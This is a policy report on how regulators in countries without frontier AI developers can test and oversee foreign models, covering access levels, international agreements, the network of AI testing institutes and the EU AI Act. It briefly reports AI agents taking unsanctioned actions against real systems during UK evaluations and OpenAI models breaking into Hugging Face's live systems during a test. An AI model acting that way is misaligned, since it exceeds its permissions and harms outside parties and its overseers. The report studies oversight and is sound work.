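# Overseeing frontier AI from countries without frontier developers: the limits of international coordination

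## What access a regulator needs and which countries have it

Public authorities oversee frontier AI by checking the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. Most of these companies are American or Chinese, but people almost everywhere use their products, so a regulator in Canberra or Nairobi often has to deal with the effects of a model whose developer is outside its authority. Governments have discussed this problem together since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. A national regulator's options depend on which parts of a developer's work it can access and whether the law lets it act on what it finds.

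### Where the developers are

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A developer state is a country whose government has direct legal power over a frontier developer, so it can summon the company's managers or search its offices under domestic law. A non-developer state uses frontier models but lacks that power. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer draw much the same distinction between developer and deployer states in *Global AI Governance*, as do Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) between producer and dependent states in *Sovereign by necessity*.

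*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies the most capable models using the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, under which a general-purpose model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Anyone with an estimate of the operations used in training can apply that test. But the threshold is fixed while the leading models keep improving, so a company could cross it long after the leaders did and qualify as a frontier developer while still far behind them.

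*Capability club*, an article published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, shortly before India's AI summit in February 2026, reports that the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while the rest of the world released 13. It also reports that the two countries host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. The article doesn't name a dataset for either figure.

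The 90% figure very probably comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which listed about 500 machines and found 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. It therefore covers only AI supercomputers, and Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list includes just 10–20% of world capacity, though they think the split between countries is broadly representative. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* puts the two countries' share of data-centre capacity at 86%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases on AI models and hardware, has a newer estimate that is lower still. Its *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records in October 2026 to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

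The 73 and the 13 are harder to trace. They may come from Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models, which Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses for its yearly index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024, or 55 in total. But Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the list, and a year later Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) showed 98 models worldwide for 2024 in its breakdown by type of release. ECFR's total of 86 could come from a version of the list between those two reports, but this is a guess.

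The combined share hardly depends on it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, uses a broader Epoch AI sample of frontier models, and Epoch AI also publishes a running total of what it calls large-scale models. The percentages for the two countries together, worked out from the published counts, lie fairly close to one another:

| Count | Period | United States | China | Both together |
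|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECFR, cutting-edge models | 2024 | not given | not given | 73 of 86 (85%) |
| Stanford HAI, notable models | 2025 | 50 | 30 | 80 of 95 (84%, with some possible double counting) |
| *Artificial Intelligence*, frontier models | 2025 | 68 | 79 | 147 of 164 (90%) |
| Epoch AI, large-scale models | all years to 2025 | over half | a quarter | over three-quarters |

Which of the two countries leads depends on the list, since China is ahead on one and well behind on another. For a foreign regulator, it is more useful to know how concentrated the production of frontier models is. *Artificial Intelligence* reports this on a standard index where a monopoly scores 10,000. Production scored only about 490 across companies in 2025, but about 5,539 across countries in 2026. A regulator elsewhere therefore has many companies to deal with, but in most cases one of the same two governments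 is behind them.

Britain and France fit the scheme badly. Google DeepMind works from London, but its American owner, based in California, has the final say over what to release and to whom. British law reaches DeepMind's London offices and staff, which is much more than Australian or Kenyan law can reach, so Britain is best described as having direct power over part of a frontier developer. The statistics are also ambiguous. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country by the location of its authors' institutions, but lists DeepMind's research under Google when it counts by organisation. Britain has one notable model for 2025 on that list and 42 on Epoch AI's running total of large-scale models, nearly as many as the whole European Union, which has 45.

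France has full power over Mistral AI, a French company that trains and releases general-purpose models. By the compute estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, neither Mistral nor Canada's Cohere had trained a model above California's compute threshold as of 30 July 2026. Countries are harder to separate by performance. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) lists Microsoft's estimates of how far each country's best model trails the American frontier: 5.3 months for China, 5.9 for South Korea, 7.0 for France, 7.7 for Britain and 7.8 for Canada. By that measure South Korea is almost level with China, which differs mainly in the number of models it produces and the computing power behind them. By either measure, France's authority over Mistral does not help a French regulator answer a question about an American model.

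### Four kinds of access

Oversight involves access to the model, to information about it, and to the developer's staff and premises, as well as the power to enforce. A regulator can have any of these without the others.

The lowest level of access to a model is the public interface, which auditors call black-box access. A regulator can use it to reproduce a complaint or check whether the model will produce illegal material in the local language, but not to find out what the model would do without its safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that the guardrails on a released model can hide the upper limit of its abilities, and that query caps may leave a tester with too few results for statistical analysis. Sampling is also an inefficient way to search such a large range of possible inputs, so the results are sensitive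 to how the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities.

A version with the safeguards removed, which ordinary customers cannot get, lets a regulator measure abilities that the guardrails would block. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test advanced models, compared the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with those of leading American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the testers ran the American models with system-level safeguards off to measure maximum capability.

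Deeper access lets a tester examine the model's internals. With grey-box access, a tester sees some of them, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and may be able to retrain the model without filters. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers that training produces) and the full record of the model's internal activity, so a tester can look for behaviour that no sampled question brought out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that these deeper kinds of access are currently highly limited and that developers decide how much access outside testers get.

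One large exception is models whose developers publish the weights, which any regulator with enough computing equipment can study without asking anyone. Kimi K3 is one such model. In the July comparison, it got to step 17 on average in a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, while the leading American models got to 28.5. In a separate test with 41 recent software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what code the target runs, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20. These results somewhat overstate what the public can do with the closed models, which are released with safeguards on. Even so, a regulator that had studied only Kimi K3 would have badly underestimated the closed models.

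Access to information means access to the developer's own test results, incident records, source code and training data, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "outside-the-box" access. A regulator can use these to learn what the developer knew before release, and whether a fault found in one country had already appeared in others. Testing cannot replace this access. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 UK AISI published an account of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests, nineteen times across ten evaluation runs. Anyone without the logs of those runs had to wait for the account to be published. Developers are also voluntarily disclosing less. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models.

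Some of the records are in the regulator's own country. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats the outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, someone who arrives after the event and sees only inputs and outputs. The business that deploys the model typically also has the instructions it gave the model, the usage logs, and the trace of each action an agent took. The paper calls this "grey-box" access, though model testers use the term differently. That business is often a local company, and a local regulator can order it to hand over the logs.

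A regulator needs access to people and premises because documents leave out the reasons for decisions. Also in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed to be isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski hold the humans responsible, who had chosen to disable the safeguards and had not isolated the environment properly. An investigator could question the models at length without learning who made that choice or what the engineers thought the isolation would prevent. Finding out requires interviewing the engineers and preferably inspecting the test environment before anyone changes it. Without such access, a regulator has to trust the developer's selection of documents.

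The power to order a change, impose a fine or take a product off the market is scarce even where testing bodies exist. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Almost every evaluation body in the sample was set up without the power to act on its findings. If such a body discovers a serious danger, it may only be able to publish the finding or write to the company. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

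### Making a rule and enforcing it abroad

Lawyers distinguish the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. A country can generally legislate about conduct abroad that has effects at home. Its parliament may, for instance, require every company that offers a model to its residents to report serious incidents, wherever the company is based. But its officials may not search an office, seize a server or compel a witness in another country without that country's consent, and courts there will often decline to collect a foreign regulator's fine. Hacker and colleagues observe that jurisdiction over digital matters is almost unlimited in theory, but that only a handful of states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", have the power to get their rules followed abroad.

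This is why a developer's presence in the country matters so much. Inspectors can visit an office and question its employees, though these seldom include the engineers who trained the model. A court can seize assets, including money that local customers still owe the developer. A legal representative is a person or firm in the country that the developer appoints to receive orders and, under some laws, to answer for a failure to obey them. If the developer has none of these, the regulator can only ask the developer or its government to cooperate, or act against local residents who use the model.

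Hacker and colleagues argue that even small jurisdictions can regulate the businesses that build services on top of a model, because these businesses are numerous and local, and most lack great market power. They concede that regulating these businesses cannot address some risks from general-purpose AI, and that foreign developers are much harder to regulate.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer earns $150 million a year, or 0.3% of its $50 billion annual revenue, from a country of five million people where it has no office. The developer would notice losing that revenue but could give it up. A local water company runs a customer-service agent on the developer's model, and the agent emails several thousand customer records to an outside address. The country's regulator wants to know whether the model or the water company's set-up was at fault, whether the leak could happen again, and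 whom to hold to account.

The regulator starts with an ordinary paid account and tries to reproduce the event. Nobody has to approve this, although the developer can close the account if the testing breaks its terms of service. If the model behaves well in 2,000 attempts, the regulator still can't tell whether the tendency is absent or a safeguard is suppressing it, perhaps one the developer added the morning after the event. To find out, it needs the version without safeguards. This is still the first kind of access, but the developer has to agree to it, and the developer's government may have to as well. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. On its face, that wording would cover a foreign regulator's testers.

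Domestic law gives the regulator access to only some of the information it needs. The water company must hand over its logs, which show what the agent read just before it sent the e-mail. The developer's incident records show whether customers in other countries have reported the same thing, but the developer can decline to share them. Access to people and premises is limited in the same way. The water company's technicians must answer questions, but the developer's engineers can refuse unless a court in their own country orders them to.

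The regulator can fine the water company and forbid it to use the agent. If parliament has passed a suitable law, the regulator can also fine the developer, but collecting the money is harder. It could try to intercept what local customers owe the developer, and would need a foreign court to collect the rest. It can also ban the model from the country without foreign consent. Much of the harm from a ban, though, would fall on the country's own hospitals, banks and software firms, and the regulator would be imposing it without knowing whether the model caused the incident.

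### Legal power and technical staff

A regulator may fail at any of these steps because the law gives it no right to go further, or because nobody on its staff could use that right. The two failures look the same from outside. Hacker and colleagues compare two budgets from 2024. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models and has a statute to enforce, had €46.5 million, well under half the €116 million of the British institute, which has no power to compel developers. In most of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, the task falls to older institutions. Four in five of the authorities involved have mandates that predate general-purpose AI, and they presumably hired their staff for other work.

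Money can partly fix a shortage of staff. A government can recruit, train people, share a testing team with its neighbours or rely on another country's assessment, although Hacker and colleagues warn that competition for talent is fiercest for staff who oversee model developers. A government that lacks legal power needs either legislation and something inside the country to enforce it against, or an agreement with a developer state. Hacker and colleagues also recommend a slower route through the international bodies that write technical standards, where each national member usually has one vote regardless of its size.

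In the hypothetical country, ten more engineers could learn far more from the water company's logs and study open-weight models in depth, but they would not help the regulator get access to the version without safeguards. If a new statute entitled the regulator to the developer's test results and the developer complied, the regulator would receive several thousand pages that it could not check without those engineers.

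## 2023 to early 2026: voluntary testing and the network of national institutes

The regulator in the water-company example cannot proceed wherever it needs the consent of the developer or the developer's government. Four international frameworks from 2023 and 2024 deal with advanced AI, but none would have secured that consent. Their drafters assumed that each government would supervise the developers within its own reach, and that developers would decide what to share with anyone else. Alongside these frameworks, testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union began to work together. This gave the smaller bodies more practical help than the frameworks did, but still no way to get access to a foreign company.

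### Who has to act under the first frameworks

At the Bletchley Park summit of 1–2 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States, agreed that many AI risks are international. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) proposed a largely national response. The signatories planned to work on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", allowing for differences in law and circumstances, and encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Nobody promised to give another country information about a particular model, so a developer in California could ignore a Kenyan official's letter citing the declaration without breaking any promise.

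At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea got 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to assess risks before releasing a model and, as appropriate, before and during its training. They also agreed to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and the text does not assign any outside body to check compliance.

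Companies should share details that are too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Under this clause, any other government depends on the company to regard it as a trusted actor. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) presents the clause alongside the promise to assess risks during training. The commitments leave the question in the paper's title open.

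Few governments qualify as home governments, because the 16 companies have their headquarters in only six countries. Nine are American, two are South Korean, two are from the United Arab Emirates, and Canada, France and China have one each. Australia, Japan, Kenya and Singapore have none. Britain helped to broker the text but probably has none either, because the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists "Google / Google DeepMind" as a single signatory, and Google's headquarters are in California. Other organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but the definition of a home government excludes most countries however many companies sign.

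The G7 countries had agreed a more generous text a few days before Bletchley, under Japan's presidency. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists eleven voluntary actions for developers. One is to share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", which need not be in the developer's home country. In practice the developer decides which authorities are relevant, and it may withhold what it regards as intellectual property. Another action is to publish a report on every significant new release, including details of the safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). These reports are probably more useful to a foreign regulator than the sharing clause, because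 the regulator can read them without asking the developer.

Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has collected companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to report every year, answer every question and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the company comes from an eligible country, that it has left no question blank and that the links work. They don't check whether the answers are true, but the OECD can ask for unpublished supporting material and delist a company whose report turns out to be inaccurate.

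Participation is patchy among the leading AI developers. When the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the form in May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. They included OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, along with the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list, although Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) had named Anthropic among the companies committed to the first round. Companies can submit a report at any time, so the list may have grown since.

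Only one of the four frameworks is a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention aims to keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch government's treaty-database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, showed 21 signatories in October 2026, including Iceland, Moldova, Japan and the United States. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026, roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep") explains that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications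 must come from countries that are.

The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls the convention "expressive hard law", a treaty in form that so far works mainly as a signal. Signatories must already avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, but they needn't pass any new rules until they ratify. The text that the Council of the EU circulated requires each party to adopt its own laws or other measures, and lets it choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to them, the EU said it would do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures". Even if the convention were in force and both Moldova and the United States had ratified it, a Moldovan regulator would still depend on what the US government chose to require of American developers. The conference of parties would monitor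 how members carry out the convention, but it would not be a court and could not impose penalties.

| Framework | Who has to act | Is it binding? | What a non-developer state receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Each government at home | No | A place in the talks and shared scientific reports |
| Hiroshima code (2023) and OECD reports (from 2025) | Organisations that take part | No | Public reports that the OECD does not verify, and confidential information if a developer thinks it appropriate |
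| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first, later more | No | Published safety frameworks, and confidential detail if a company counts the state as a trusted actor |
| Council of Europe convention (opened 2024) | Each party, through its own measures | Once five parties have ratified | A forum for the parties and general cooperation among them |

### How Britain's institute obtained models

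Britain founded the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, around the time of the Bletchley summit, without waiting for a framework to give it access to models. It told the UK Parliament that the institute was the first such body in the world. *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the institute's three core functions as testing advanced systems, doing safety research, and setting up ways to exchange information at home and abroad. The government wanted the tests ready in time for the models due in 2024, but the institute couldn't compel developers to take part, so the tests depended on what developers would agree to.

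Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but that three of them had not done so by late April 2024, according to Politico. Politico's sources said that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models without having given the institute access. Anthropic had already released models in March without a British pre-release test. It isn't clear how firm the original promise was, because the Bletchley Declaration contains no such pledge and public accounts of the side agreement were vague about who would hand over what.

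Anthropic and Meta raised different problems with pre-deployment testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "a nice idea but very difficult to implement" and said that the company was still working out with the institute how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. Engineers can solve Anthropic's practical problem with time, but better engineering wouldn't resolve Meta's objection. If developers deal mainly with their home government, other countries can get information only through that government.

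Britain largely escaped this problem by working with the United States. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum on testing. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes plans to align the two institutes' methods, explore staff exchanges, share information about models' capabilities and risks, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. In June 2024 Anthropic gave UK AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before release, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart under the memorandum. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1, both before release. The tests covered skills such as hacking, biology and software development.

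Voluntary access can therefore work, even for a country where the developer isn't based. But Britain had unusual things to offer, including a large, well-funded team of specialists and a close partnership with the developers' home government. Few other countries without frontier developers have either, and even Britain's access came into dispute in 2026.

### The network and its change of name

Britain and the United States also promised to develop similar partnerships with other countries. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Six months later, on 21 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European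 Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join as separate members. Kenya, which had not signed it, became the only African member.

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Members would study the risks of advanced models, agree on good ways to test them, look for shared approaches to interpreting the results, and share information and tools with countries at all levels of development. The text on each area includes the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members may share results from their domestic evaluations, for instance, but nothing obliges them to. The statement creates no common budget or permanent staff. Governments and foundations announced more than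 $11 million at the launch, but this was for research on AI-generated content, such as ways to detect fakes, and not for running the network.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became coordinator at the same meeting. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the network's evolving priorities and the need for evaluation science to keep up with the technology. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the word's removal from the name.

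The official explanation is plausible, since testing methods had become most of the network's work. But two important members had also already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" early in 2025, and the Trump administration then turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the American change as a pivot away from safety, which continued when the institute's industry consortium also dropped the word. A neutral title probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network, although no member has given that as a reason.

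The network was still active in the summer of 2026, with the same ten members. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference and completed their first joint guidance document. It explains to third-party evaluators how to define what a test is for, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep logs and find errors. The members planned to turn next to agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own.

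### What the members tested together

The network ran three joint testing exercises in its first year. Shortly before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had already published. They tested general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a supplied text. The teams found that small differences in method, and in how a provider had optimised the model to run efficiently, could change the results. This was useful to learn early, because two countries could otherwise test the same model, get different scores and wrongly conclude that the model was behaving differently.

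Singapore led a larger exercise on languages in early 2025. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Both a language model and human reviewers graded the answers. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the pattern varied with the type of harm. The automatic grader and the human reviewers sometimes disagreed, so a country that relied on automatic grading alone could misjudge how safe a model was in its own language. The participants also concluded that literal translation is often not enough and prompts need to fit the local culture.

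By mid-2025 the members had moved on to testing agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led a separate part on cybersecurity. The tests used tasks from public benchmarks and a mix of open-weight and closed models. The main purpose was to work out how to test agents, and the participants put much less weight on the scores. The published reports on the language and agent exercises list nine participants, which do not include the United States.

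None of the three reports describes a test of an unreleased model. The pilot and the language exercise used models whose weights anyone could download. In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested unreleased models, but they did so outside the network, with the two companies that had agreed to the tests. Kenya and Singapore belonged to the same network as Britain, but membership didn't give them the access Britain had negotiated for itself.

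### What members without developers gained

The language exercise was probably the most valuable for a country like Kenya. Developers have little commercial reason to test a model thoroughly in Kiswahili, and Kenyan reviewers can judge whether a refusal in Kiswahili is adequate, which an English-speaking evaluator can't. The network has since adopted the point as a general principle. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026), the members agree that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures because safeguards may work differently from place to place. Some of the benefit reaches countries outside the network, such as India, where Telugu is mainly spoken.

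Members also got methods they could use in their own countries. Singapore's institute wrote a paper for the network on testing whole AI systems instead of bare models, in realistic settings and with realistic data. This suits a regulator whose legal powers cover only local businesses, because those businesses use such systems, for example a water company's customer-service agent. France's institute advised evaluators with little time, money or computing power to first identify which decision a test should inform, then start with quick tests and go deeper only if these show a problem.

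How much training the members' staff received is less clear. Members promised in the mission statement to share information and technical tools, and they have held technical workshops, but the network has no school or exchange scheme of its own. Staff who translated prompts and argued over grades for a joint exercise surely learned from it. That would help with the shortage of skilled staff, but a few workshops a year won't turn a small office into a testing institute.

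None of this gave members a right to access a model or a developer's records, or obliged them to share their results with one another. If the Canadian institute found a serious flaw in an American model, the mission statement would allow it to warn Kenya but wouldn't require it to. In February 2026 the members still listed "What information should be shared, and what should not?" among their open questions. Canada's institute has since argued for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or get round a model's safeguards. That rule is sensible for publication, but a regulator investigating an incident may need those same details, and the network has no agreed procedure for passing them on in confidence.

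Many countries don't even get the shared methods directly. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, nine are members of the network and another five are represented only through the EU. The other 14 are not represented, among them Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Rwanda and Ukraine. China's absence also limits what members can learn about Chinese models. They can ask an American government body about an American model at network meetings, but for a Chinese model they have only the published weights, where these exist, and whatever they can arrange separately with Beijing.

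### The promises made in New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was aimed more directly at the countries the network had left out. The network's members also planned to meet there to compare their methods against real uses of AI. The governments at the summit emphasised access to AI and the skills to use it. Their declaration refers to a voluntary charter on spreading basic AI resources more widely, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, and guidance on training workers. Several developers separately promised to publish anonymised information about how people use their models and to improve testing across languages and local contexts.

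The companies' promises could help a regulator in a small country more than the governments' declaration does. If a developer published usage figures by country, officials could see which industries rely on a model before something goes wrong. Better tests in local languages would find some of the faults the network's exercise pointed to. But the developers would run the tests and choose which figures to publish. If funded, the governments' measures would ease the shortage of skilled staff and equipment. Nobody in New Delhi offered foreign regulators the right to see a developer's records or question its engineers.

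### The argument over voluntary cooperation

Speed is the best argument for the voluntary approach. UK AISI was testing an unreleased model within eight months of its founding, and the network had finished a joint test before it formally existed. In contrast, the Council of Europe's convention, which will be binding, had only one ratification more than two years after it opened for signature. A developer that cooperates willingly may also lend its engineers and explain odd results, which is hard to require by law. When the Seoul commitments were made, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said he expected them to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

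Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls the network "one of the most tangible policy innovations" of the summits and wants to link its work with the UN's scientific panel on AI. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, points to aviation, where governments replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single framework and accidents fell dramatically. The comparison supports shared measurement, but the aviation system goes much further than the network. It rests on a treaty with obligations for states, and a country can refuse entry to an unsafe foreign aircraft. The network's members have agreed on how to run a test, but not on what anyone must do when a model fails it.

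Voluntary testing left the institute with no remedy in April 2024 against developers that held back their models. A month later, Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The government replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Voluntary testing also favours governments that already have influence. A developer with time for only one or two outside testers will choose those with the best specialists or the most power over its business, and a regulator in a country that brings in 0.3% of its revenue is unlikely to be among them.

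Governments should respond to Clegg's complaint about separate hoops in every country by cutting duplicate testing. Ten governments don't each need to repeat the same dangerous-capability test, and every additional team with a version of the model that lacks safeguards is another place from which it could leak. One competent institute could test on behalf of the others. But the others would then need two things that the network's founding documents don't provide: a dependable right to the results, including the unwelcome ones, and a way to have their own questions put to the developer.

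Even prominent supporters of the Seoul commitments regarded them as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Such regulation would most help countries with frontier developers, because other countries have trouble enforcing their laws against companies abroad.

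## 2024 to 2026: what the EU's AI law can demand of foreign developers

The EU has made the most serious attempt to overcome that trouble. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts legal duties on any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model to the EU, wherever the company is based. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which the member states and the European Commission share enforcement. The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate developers and fine them. It acts for a market of about 450 million people, so a developer has far more to lose by ignoring it than by ignoring the regulator in the water-company example.

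### What brings a foreign model under the law

The duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. According to the European Commission's guidance, they apply even if the developer is established outside the EU or offers the model for free. A Californian company therefore has to comply if it lets Estonian firms use its model through an API, the interface by which other software calls a model.

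Every such developer must document the model, give technical information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Systemic risks are large-scale, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and offensive hacking among them.

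The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less dangerous than its size suggests, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is more dangerous than its size suggests. According to its list of frequently asked questions, the Commission can also change the threshold without a new law as the leading models improve.

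Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026, roughly "the European AI law faces its practical enforcement test"). A Chinese company that offers a large open-weight model in Europe has the same safety obligations to the Commission as OpenAI. When a model was released matters more than whether its weights are open, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply.

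A company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there, according to the text of the law reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative must check that the developer has written the required documentation, and must keep a copy available to the authorities for ten years, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54* summarises. But the representative may be a small compliance firm with no access to the model and no say over its release, and a developer can still stall the authorities from abroad.

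### What developers report under the Code of Practice

The Act states the safety duties in a few general sentences. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. A company may sign the code to show how it complies, or prove in another way that it meets the same legal duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign.

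Under the safety chapter, a signatory must normally send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a systemic-risk model. The report describes the model, its abilities, and how the company assessed and reduced the risks. It also includes the findings of any outside evaluators and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must update the report if that explanation is no longer convincing. It must also report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the harm, such as five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach.

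These reports contain much of what the regulator in the water-company example needed and couldn't get, but only the AI Office receives them in full. The code provides for public summaries where they would help reduce risks, but a company can leave out commercially sensitive details.

### Information, testing and fines

If the European Commission isn't satisfied, Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The developer may reply through lawyers but remains responsible for what they write.

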